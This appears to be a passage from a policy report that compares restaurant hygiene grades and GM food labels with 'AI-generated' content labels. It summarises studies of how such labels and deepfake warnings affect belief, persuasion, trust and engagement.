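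Ho and colleagues found the problem while designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and surrounding King County. Food poisoning admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles looked different, they extended the original hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added state records of reported illnesses.

The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It affected the south of the state, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and peaked around 1994. Cases were already falling when restaurant grading began, and they also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

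| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. It therefore wrongly attributed the effect of the outbreak's end to the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the rest of Southern California, as if grading had started there, they found an equally large apparent effect.

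The statistical model's second fault was to assume that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. It used the other illnesses as a comparison, but they rose there while food poisoning fell. With Southern California as the comparison group and this assumption removed, the effect of grading disappeared.

Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the benefits of its grades might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that such benefits should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, where inspectors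 needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the drop appeared at once and at the same size across ten counties, which the outbreak explains better than the grades do.

Hygiene grades may still be useful. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, and they warn in their working paper that the corrected methods could miss even a substantial effect on illness. Customers seem to react to poor scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants in San Francisco by 12%, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. But the Transparency Policy Project notes that grades can become less informative, citing grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors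 in New York.

### What this predicts for AI labels

AI labels will probably change what people read, buy or share only slightly on average, perhaps by a few percent. Large average losses of readers in trials on real news sites would count against this prediction. However, nutrition labels describe what a product contains, and people may object more strongly to how something is made. Labels on genetically modified food test that possibility more directly.

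Labels should matter most when they surprise people. More readers would be surprised to learn that a machine wrote a personal essay than a weather summary. Researchers could test this by adapting the approach of Barahona and colleagues, asking people who they think wrote each item before adding the labels. The effect should be largest where readers had assumed a human author, and it should shrink over the years if people come to expect AI everywhere.

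The Chilean evidence suggests that readers put off by an AI label on a report of a council meeting will look for another report of the same meeting rather than give up local news. If every report carries the label, or there is only one report, the label may not change what they read at all.

Surveys and online experiments probably exaggerate these effects. Like Crosetto's shoppers, participants who read one labelled article and then rate their trust in it know they are being studied, and the label may be the most noticeable thing on the page. The food studies don't provide a fixed rate for converting such results into real behaviour, since the laboratory effect was 17 times as large as the real-world effect in one comparison and about twice as large in another. They do suggest that experiments are more reliable for finding which wording works best than for measuring how well it works.

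Publishers may respond to AI disclosure rules more than their readers do, particularly where changing how they produce articles is cheap. A study that measured only clicks would miss those changes.

The Los Angeles case also shows that the effects of other events can be mistaken for the effects of labelling. EU deployers had to start labelling in August 2026, when AI systems and public opinion about them were changing quickly. If trust in online news falls over the following year, a scandal over a fake video could be the cause, just as contaminated eggs were in California. A convincing study would need either several years of earlier data and a comparison group exposed to the same events, or a trial that shows labels to randomly chosen readers.

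### Reformulating a way of working

A cereal maker can avoid a warning label by taking out sugar, but a publisher that wants to avoid an AI label has to change how it produces its writing. It can return to human writers or have someone review AI drafts to qualify for the EU's editorial exemption.

These options differ in cost, as recipe changes do. A newspaper whose editors already check every article is like the yogurt maker, because it can qualify for the exemption with little extra work. A website with two employees that publishes a thousand machine-written articles a day is more like the cookie maker. It couldn't review them all and stay in business, so it has to accept the label or break the rule.

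If the label is meant to protect writers, the only improvement is to have a person write the text instead. If it is meant to improve accuracy, carefully reviewing the AI's text may help more than switching to a human author, who may make more errors than the machine if they check nothing.

The largest difference from food is that a publisher can avoid the label without improving the product. A cereal cut from 380 to 349 calories per 100 grams to get under the legal limit still contains fewer calories, whereas reviewing an article may not change it at all. Suppose a site publishes 100 machine-written articles a week and ten contain a serious error. If its editors check the articles properly and correct six of the errors, readers get four errors and no labels. If the editors skim each article for ten seconds and correct nothing, and regulators accept this as review, readers get ten errors and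 no labels. Counting labels would not distinguish these cases, so any study of reformulation in publishing would also have to check the articles for errors.

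## Does a label about how something was made turn people against it?

Labels on genetically modified (GM) food are the closest precedent for "AI-generated" labels, because both describe how something was made. GM food comes from crops whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, and more than 60 countries now require a label on it, according to *Is it Time for Canada to Institute Mandatory Labelling* (Klein, Malla and Forestell, 2026). Unlike a sugar warning, a GM label doesn't give shoppers a reason that a nutritionist would recognise for avoiding the food. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that eating GM crops harms people. Yet *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) cites surveys in which 39% of Americans in 2016, and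 49% in 2018, said that GM ingredients made food worse for their health.

### Warning or reassurance?

Food companies predicted that shoppers would read a GM label as a warning. In 2002, a Canadian industry representative told a parliamentary committee that up to 40% of consumers would think labelled food was unsafe, and that manufacturers would therefore reject Canadian corn, canola and soybeans (FoodNavigator, *GM labelling*, 2002). An opponent of labelling quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Consumers Process Information at Heart of Debate Over Labeling* (2002) expected manufacturers to ask their suppliers for only non-GM ingredients, which would "eliminate choice". Craig Winters, who ran an American campaign for labels, replied that people making such arguments were trying to keep the public from knowing what they ate.

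Others predicted that labelling would calm fears. People may worry more about a technology when they think companies are hiding it, and a label lets them decide for themselves whether to eat the food.

A label can reduce sales by informing people who already object to a product or by turning others against it, so a fall in sales alone doesn't show that the label changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people regularly buy a brand of cornflakes, and ten of them object to GM food but don't know that the cornflakes contain any. If a label appears and those ten switch brands, it has informed them without changing their minds. If five others who had no opinion also switch because they take the label for a warning, it has created a new aversion and may have misled them. Economists call this second case a signalling effect.

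In 2014, the economists Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk ran two controlled experiments with hypothetical food choices to test whether people who saw a GM label became more concerned than people who saw the same product without one. They found "no consistent statistically significant" difference, as quoted in *GMO Labels Don't Scare Shoppers Away* (2015), an article by EWG, a group that supported labelling. But *How consumers use mandatory genetic engineering (GE) labels* (Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak, 2018) cites a 2003 auction experiment in which labels did bias people's decisions.

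### Opinions in Vermont

Vermont is the only American state that has enforced its own GM labelling law. From 1 July 2016, packaged food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients had to carry a plain statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it, but the labels stayed on many packets for months.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 responses from telephone surveys in Vermont and online surveys in the rest of the country. They compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere and concluded that the labels had reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. This result is the best evidence that labels reassure people, but it looks weaker when we compare the five survey rounds.

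| Survey | Opposition in Vermont (1 to 5) | Concern in the rest of the US (1 to 5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Opposition in Vermont jumped just before the labels arrived, dropped sharply afterwards, and by March 2017 was almost back to its level of three years earlier. The 19% fall comes from a statistical model that allows for separate trends in Vermont and elsewhere, so it assumes that part of the rise before July 2016 would have continued. A model without those trends gives a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7% of Vermont's earlier average. The two surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM food, while other Americans said how worried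 they were about it as a health hazard. The comparison still works if answers to both questions would have moved in parallel without labelling, but nobody can check that.

The jump in opposition in March 2016 may have had more to do with publicity than with food. Congress was then debating whether to override Vermont's law, and national brands were announcing that they would comply with it. Kolodinsky and Lusk assumed that Vermont had seen no campaigns to sway opinion, because legislators passed the law without a referendum, but campaigners told other researchers that they had run major campaigns across the state after it passed. Opposition may therefore have fallen in late 2016 partly because the debate had ended. The surveys are more persuasive as evidence against the food companies' prediction that the label would work as a warning. If it had, Vermonters should have been more hostile to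 GM food in March 2017 than before, and they weren't.

One reason is that most of them never noticed it. Kolodinsky and colleagues analysed telephone interviews with 942 Vermont adults and found that nearly a third had seen a GM label. Of those, about half said they had used it to buy or avoid what they already wanted to, and 13%, or about 4% of everyone interviewed, said it had influenced their preferences in one direction or the other. These answers are self-reported, and shoppers may not know what influenced them.

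### Purchases in Vermont

Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, examined what people bought to find out what a compulsory GMO label added to the voluntary labels already in use. Since 2010, American manufacturers have been able to pay for a "Non-GMO Project Verified" label, which claims that a product is not GM and is checked by an independent organisation. Shoppers could therefore avoid GM food before any law required a label.

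*Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, a 2021 working paper, uses supermarket scanner data on breakfast cereal from 2012 to 2017. It compares Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mix of Maine counties where cereal sales had previously followed the same pattern. Maine had passed a similar law that would take effect only if other states acted too, and it never took effect.

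The compulsory label had no detectable effect on sales of either GM or non-GMO cereal, though a fall of about two percentage points in GM cereal's market share would also be consistent with the data. Earlier surveys and laboratory studies had suggested a much larger effect, with people willing to pay on average over 40% more for non-GM food.

The earlier debate over the law changed sales more than the label itself did. Between May 2013, when the bill passed Vermont's lower house, and March 2016, the market share of non-GMO cereal grew by 1.55 percentage points more in Vermont than in its synthetic twin. That is a large increase for products with an average share of around 4% in the states that debated such laws. The rise was also larger in shops just inside Vermont's border than in shops just outside it that received the same local television. Demand for non-GMO products grew in other states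 that considered a labelling law, even where voters rejected it. Adalja and colleagues attribute 36% of the take-up of new non-GMO products to differences in awareness connected with these debates.

A study of other foods found a small, brief reaction. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* used weekly sales from around 200 supermarkets in Vermont, Oregon and Washington. Its published version, *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), reports that sales of labelled soup in Vermont fell by 5.9% in July 2016. Sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and sales of organic products by 1.7%. All three changes then reversed, and soup sales rose by 6% after the law ended.

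The two studies conflict less than they appear to, since a dip that lasts a month is hard to see in averages over three or six months. Both are also limited because shoppers in the comparison states saw labelled packets too. Grow's *The Food Label Effect* explains that Campbell's, the soup manufacturer, had put the same label on its cans nationwide. The big cereal companies had done the same in small print from April 2016. Vermonters differed in that the local news had told them about the labels, so the soup study mainly measures the effect of attention.

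### How labelled food disappeared from European shops

Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère recall in the economics magazine Choices (2003) that the first GM food in British supermarkets, a tomato puree from California, sold well when it was introduced in 1996. It was voluntarily labelled and cheaper than ordinary puree. GM soybeans arrived in Europe later that year, and environmental groups protested fiercely. The EU made labels compulsory in 1997. By 2003, Carter and Gruère reported, it was "virtually impossible" to find a product labelled as GM in shops in the EU or Japan.

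Shoppers had little opportunity to reject food labelled as GM, because retailers and manufacturers removed it first. In 1998 they began announcing voluntary bans, and companies including Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé dropped GM ingredients. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, sometimes using lower-quality or more expensive ingredients, according to Carter, Gruère and colleagues (2012) in *California's Proposition 37*. The change has lasted, and in 2022 the consultancy PG Economics wrote that the European food supply chain had responded to the legislation by providing only non-GM products.

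In a reply to two philosophers, Carter and Gruère (2003) accepted that compulsory labels give people autonomy, since nobody eats labelled food unknowingly, but denied that the labels had given people a choice. A French experiment had found that some shoppers would buy GM food at a lower price, and those shoppers could no longer do so. In *What labelling policy for consumer choice?*, Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2008) concluded that Canada's voluntary system had also added very little choice.

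The label was probably not the only cause. Europeans had just been through the mad cow crisis, when officials had assured them that beef was safe, and retailers might have dropped GM ingredients under pressure from protesters even without a labelling law. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Jos Bijman, cited by CropChoice, argued that companies imposed the bans more to gain an advantage over competitors than to satisfy consumers. But labels made the remaining GM products easy to find. When stricter EU rules took effect in April 2004, Greenpeace offices in most member states were asking retailers and food producers about their policies on GM ingredients, and a labelled product on the shelf would have contradicted any claim to avoid them.

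### Why a supermarket fears the label more than its customers do

A supermarket is a gatekeeper, because it decides what its customers can choose from. Suppose one sells 100,000 packets of its own biscuits a week, one per customer, and makes 10p profit on each. Replacing GM soya oil with conventional oil adds half a penny per packet, or £500 a week. If a GM label would put off more than 5% of the biscuit buyers, keeping the GM oil would lose the shop more than £500 a week, so it changes the recipe, even if 94% of the buyers don't mind.

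The threshold is much lower if annoyed customers take all their shopping elsewhere. If each normally brings in £2 of profit a week, losing 250 people, or 0.25% of the biscuit buyers, is enough to justify the change.

No customer will switch supermarkets to get biscuits made with GM oil, since the saving is half a penny at most. Most early GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers no visible benefit; the cheap tomato puree was an exception. The manufacturer's decision therefore depends far more on the customers most hostile to GM than on the average customer.

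British surveys suggest that enough customers were hostile to GM food to matter to retailers. More than a quarter of Tesco's customers wanted no GM ingredients in their food, according to Just Food. An August 2003 industry survey, reported in Marketing Week's *Big Food backtracks on Frankenstein projects* (2003), found that 27% of respondents would prefer not to buy GM food but only 13% checked labels for it. Monsanto, a GM seed company, took this as evidence that few consumers really rejected its technology, but even 13% could be far too many customers for a retailer to lose.

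Selling own-brand products made supermarkets even more cautious. A supermarket has to answer complaints about products sold under its own name, which it could otherwise leave to the manufacturer. Levidow and Bijman argue in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* that the growth of own-brand products made European retailers more vulnerable to consumer concerns.

American companies faced different costs. Carter and colleagues point out that between 70% and 80% of processed food in the United States contains some corn, canola or soy, and that farmers there grow mainly GM varieties of these crops. Changing every recipe would have been expensive, and a cereal company that accepted the label knew its main competitors would carry it too. Kellogg's and General Mills labelled their products and kept selling them. Some manufacturers preferred to withdraw products from Vermont,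 which has fewer people than many cities, rather than label them for that state alone. Thomas and colleagues cite news reports that one supermarket chain expected to lose at least 3,000 products there because their makers would not label them.

Gatekeepers who have promised to exclude something can come to depend on labels. GMWatch, a campaign website, reported that European food retailers had asked the European Parliament to require labels and traceability for all products of new gene-editing techniques. Without them, a shop cannot tell whether what its suppliers deliver is consistent with the promise it made to customers.

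### Milk hormones, irradiation and the origin of meat

In the 1990s, American farmers began injecting cows with rBST, a synthetic hormone that increases milk production. Federal regulators did not require a label, because the milk was indistinguishable from other milk, and a court struck down Vermont's attempt to require one. Dairies instead voluntarily labelled milk from untreated cows. Jane Kolodinsky and colleagues cite two studies of these labels with different results. Kolodinsky's 2008 study found that the labels informed people without arousing negative feelings. In an experiment published by Kanter and colleagues in 2009, however, seeing hormone-free milk made people less willing to buy conventional milk, even though its packaging had not changed. If the second result is right, labelling one product as free of something can stigmatise another that carries no label.

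Irradiated food, which producers expose to radiation to kill bacteria and parasites, has a more alarming label. American rules require a symbol and a statement such as "treated with radiation". In a paper published in 2002, Fox, Hayes and Shogren used experimental auctions to test reactions to irradiated pork. People bid more after reading a favourable description of irradiation and less after an unfavourable one. They also bid less after reading both, even though the unfavourable text was unscientific and came from an advocacy group. Like the Vermont evidence, this suggests that what people hear about a process can matter more than the notice on the packet.

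Shoppers hardly reacted to country-of-origin labels on meat. American shops had to put them on beef and pork from 2009 until Congress repealed the requirement in 2015. Supporters expected shoppers to favour American meat, but Taylor and Tonsor found in 2013 that demand had not changed and that the typical shopper did not know about the rule. The labels showed where meat came from, not how it was produced, and few people think Canadian beef is dangerous, so this case is better evidence of how easily people overlook a label than of whether labels create stigma.

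### What decides between stigma, indifference and reassurance

A label's wording and design can make a neutral fact look like a warning. Brazil marks GM food with a yellow triangle that resembles a caution sign, while the United States uses a friendlier logo with the word "bioengineered". Research summarised in FoodIngredientsFirst's *US research examines how GMO labeling affects consumer food purchasing decisions* found that shoppers can read a green logo as an endorsement and a yellow one as a caution. Even a neutral label may draw attention to the drawbacks of GM food and away from its price. This implies that an "AI-generated" label will put off more people than one that also mentions a human editor, and that "manipulated", a word in the EU's legal text, will put off more still. A small grey "AI" in a corner may have no effect because nobody sees it.

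Who imposes the label may also matter. In a survey that Lusk and Rozan published in 2008, people who believed that the American government required GM labels were more likely to think GM food unsafe. They may have inferred danger from the rule, or people who already feared the food may have assumed that the government regulated it. Campbell's, by contrast, announced its labels before Vermont's law took effect and presented them as a sign of openness. A newspaper that voluntarily explains how it uses AI could therefore lose less trust than one whose readers know that its label is compulsory. Governments that introduce AI labels with warnings about fraud and deepfakes make people more likely to infer danger from the rule. Researchers could test the effect of compulsion by telling only half of the participants that the law requires the label.

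Whether people use a label depends on their existing opinions. In the Vermont survey, opponents of GM food were much more likely than neutral respondents to act on the label, and less likely to say that it had changed their preferences. An AI label should likewise mostly affect readers who already object to AI, and have little effect on those who don't care. An average across all readers would hide this difference.

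A compulsory label can have little effect when shoppers can already look for a voluntary one, such as "non-GMO". Jura Liaukonyte, one of the cereal researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* that shoppers who care about GM ingredients have "already made their choices". Readers who want to avoid AI text have no label that is as familiar and well checked. While that remains true, an AI label should sway more readers than Vermont's GM label swayed shoppers, but its effect should shrink if a trusted "human-made" mark becomes common.

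Labels also change how people see unlabelled products. In a Cornell University experiment, people became more willing to buy unlabelled fruit and vegetables after seeing other produce labelled as genetically modified, according to Food in Canada's *Study finds non-GM produce earns 'halo effect' under new labelling laws*. The equivalent for AI would be an implied authenticity effect, in which readers trust unlabelled articles more because other articles carry labels. That would benefit human writers and, equally, publishers who break the rule by leaving AI articles unlabelled.

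Gatekeepers such as editors, advertisers, broadcasters and online platforms could still make labelled AI content rare even if most readers turn out to be indifferent, because some of them have reputations that a small number of angry customers could damage. But AI saves much more than half a penny, so a publisher may gain from using it even if the label drives some readers away. Suppose an AI draft saves a local newspaper £40 on a council report that earns £60 from advertising. If the label drives away half the report's readers, the paper loses £30 and is still £10 better off. A health magazine that saves £300 by using AI for an article on diets, but loses 1% of its £50,000 subscription income over the label, is £200 worse off.

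Publishers that obey the rule are therefore likely to accept the label on cheap, routine text and keep AI away from the work that their reputation depends on. Checking which kinds of labelled article are still on sale a few years after a mandate would test this prediction. An experiment that shows readers a labelled article would not test it, because it would miss publishers' decisions about what to sell, and the European shops never stocked the labelled product.

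## Do AI labels change what people believe, trust and click on?

Experiments suggest that AI labels make people a little less likely to believe content but do little to make it less persuasive. Disclosing AI use also reduces trust in authors, and on TikTok it has reduced the number of likes they get. Belief, persuasion, trust and engagement can change independently. For example, a reader might doubt the figures in an AI-written article about rent controls but still be persuaded by its argument. A reader who believes the whole article might still cancel their subscription because the newspaper no longer pays reporters.

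### Belief

Most experiments on AI labels recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not resemble the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, the researchers showed all of them an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

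The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by about 3% of the range of its own scale. The label did not make people more worried about misinformation in online news generally.

Half of the participants had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but it did the opposite. Their figures imply that the label reduced perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by 0.08 points among those who had. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the label's effect, the effect may be smaller today.

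Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect on news headlines in 2024. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, explain that the label made headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing, whether they were true or false, because people assumed AI had produced the whole story. This assumption is often wrong, because human reporters work on many AI-assisted articles. A shopper would make a similar mistake by reading "contains GM soya oil" on a packet of biscuits and concluding that the wheat was modified too.

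In October 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 3,223 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading. An "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The label helped because all the images were misleading, but the experiment didn't test its effect on accurate content.

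### The implied authenticity effect

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 simulated posts, each with a caption and an image. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims paired with each kind of image were true. One group of participants saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

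| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More correct |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

The benefit in the first row is small. Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although this difference was only just statistically significant.

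Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true. The second mistake is the implied authenticity effect, which Cornell's researchers observed with unlabelled fruit and vegetables. Suppose somebody posts a real photograph of a 2015 flood and says it shows yesterday's storm. The photograph correctly carries no AI label, so readers who are used to seeing labels on fakes may be more likely to believe the caption.

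The experiment may exaggerate both mistakes. The researchers asked participants to identify false claims and told those who saw labels about the labelling system, which may have encouraged them to use the labels as clues. The researchers also found too few real posts that used an AI image to illustrate a true claim, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, asked 877 people in Germany whether the events shown in twelve Instagram-style posts had really happened. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about 0.05.

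This ratio gives a rough idea of when incomplete labelling does more harm than good. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that four large platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects such as war and disasters. Suppose a user sees three deepfakes, one of them labelled. Belief in the labelled one falls by 0.27, and if the German result also applies to unlabelled fakes, belief in each of the other two rises by about 0.05. The labels still help on balance, and would until unlabelled fakes outnumbered labelled ones by more than five to one. The calculation leaves out misleading captions on real photographs, which would make the balance worse, and accurate posts with real photographs, which people would rightly trust more.

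This spillover may be weaker for text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found none among headlines. A photograph looks like evidence that something happened, so seeming authentic matters more for an unlabelled photograph than for an unlabelled paragraph. Few experiments have looked for the spillover in text, and none of those described here tested full-length articles.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

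A label can convince viewers that a video is fake without removing the video's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched what appeared to be secret footage of a local official admitting to a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

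| Second experiment: what participants saw | Share who judged the official guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% |
| Real video, false warning that it was a deepfake | 65.8% |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% |

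The specific warning had a large effect, but nearly half of the people who read it still relied on the deepfake. Even among viewers who had seen a warning and said the video was fake, 45% to 54% judged the person guilty because of the video, depending on the experiment. The false warning also worked, so an official who had really confessed could benefit from persuading a platform to label the footage as AI-generated.

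The official was fictional, as participants could probably guess. A viewer may reasonably take a fake confession in an invented story as a hint about the plot, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each row of the table.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video's content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings given by people who had only read about the accident. With these larger samples, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but this story was fictional too.

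Research on real politicians suggests that viewers' feelings may be harder to correct than their beliefs. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made American and Dutch viewers less likely to believe deepfakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, but that may be too late if the deepfake appears just before an election.

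A small icon would probably have less effect than the warnings tested in the experiments. Viewers there had to read a full sentence before the video began, and Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds.

### Persuasion

Labels have made almost no difference to how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views before and after reading one message. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

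The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more). The label might therefore remove up to about a sixth of a message's effect, but it is very unlikely to remove most of it.

Participants noticed the label, and 94.6% of those told that AI had written the message believed it. But the label may not have surprised them much, because among people who saw no label, only 39% thought a human had written the message, while 31% thought AI had and the rest were unsure. In Chile, warnings had little lasting effect on cereals that shoppers already thought were high in calories. AI labels may also have little lasting effect on text that many readers already suspect was written by AI.

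The word "expert" in the AI label may also help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no fall in perceived accuracy, while Wang and colleagues, who named ChatGPT, did. No disclosure law requires publishers to call their language model an expert. However, wording may not explain the whole difference, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang on articles that also found no significant effect on accuracy or credibility.

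Wang and colleagues found that their label did not reduce support for basic income either. This is weaker evidence because they measured support only after people had read the article. The article may not have changed anyone's mind, in which case there was no effect for the label to reduce.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive when labelled as AI-generated because they relied on logic and evidence. They expect a label to reduce persuasion more when AI text sounds personal. Readers can weigh a good argument without trusting the writer, but someone reading "I lost my job because of this law" has to trust that the writer exists. An AI label would remove the reason to believe that message, whereas a label on a list of statistics only gives the reader a reason to check them.

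### Trust in the author

LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, reports that Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required.

This result is evidence against the idea, based on Campbell's early GM labels, that a newspaper could protect its reputation by disclosing AI use before it had to. Voluntary disclosure still reduces trust, though possibly by less than compulsory disclosure, so authors have a reason to conceal their AI use.

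More detailed disclosure does not necessarily help. LeeYouk describes an experiment with detailed news disclosures that covered AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they preferred the detail, and it led them to check sources more often, but it reduced both their trust and their subscriptions. A long explanation may draw attention to risks that readers would not consider if the label just said "AI".

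The stated reason for using AI also affects how people react. In an experiment by Li and Lu, also cited by LeeYouk, people reacted better to an AI-generated news picture if the publisher said it protected somebody's privacy than if it said the picture saved money. Even so, generated pictures reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs. Raj, Berg and Seamans found a persistent bias against creative work disclosed as AI-made, which suggests that disclosure may particularly harm artists and novelists.

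### Likes, shares and subscriptions

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares audience reactions before and after TikTok required creators to disclose AI-generated content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the resulting drop in likes at 7% to 8%.

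TikTok didn't assign the labels at random, so posts whose creators declared AI use may have differed from others in ways that also affected likes. But the researchers also found lower engagement in controlled experiments. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) attribute the fall mainly to weaker parasocial connections, meaning many followers' one-sided feeling that they know a creator. Viewers assume that a creator who used AI made less effort, and the fall is smaller when the creator signals that the work took a lot of effort.

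A 2026 study by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer supports this explanation. Sørensen writes in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that users liked and shared posts less when labels described them as AI-generated or AI-enhanced, and that the effect was strongest for emotional posts.

When researchers ask people what they would do with a post labelled as AI-generated, they have often found that the label has no effect. In the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, an "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on a post. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested labels with varying detail on 105 participants. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but did not affect engagement.

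Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in content. Participants in the survey experiments saw a single misleading image from a stranger, so they had no relationship with the creator that a label could damage. Many TikTok users see videos from people they follow. A survey may also be too small to detect a 7% change that is clear in a million posts.

AI writing doesn't seem to put readers off. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that AI-written posts on LinkedIn received more engagement than others, and cites an estimate that AI writes more than 40% of the site's long posts. The writing may not be the cause, since people who use AI may also be better at attracting attention in other ways. The study didn't compare labelled posts with unlabelled ones, so it doesn't contradict the TikTok result. Readers may enjoy a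 post but like it less once they learn that AI wrote it.

### "AI-generated" or "may mislead"?

An alternative to a process label is harm wording, such as "could mislead people", which describes the content's possible effects. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two, again using only misleading AI images. Their second experiment, with 4,356 participants, combined the wordings.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
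|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

The label "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-Generated", a statistically significant difference. It also reduced willingness to share and like the post, while "AI-Generated" did not. This supports the expectation that the EU's legal wording, "generated or manipulated", would reduce trust in an accurate article more than "AI-generated" alone.

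Participants said the label "AI-Generated" best explained how the image was made. But they also used it to judge whether the post was true, which the label cannot show.

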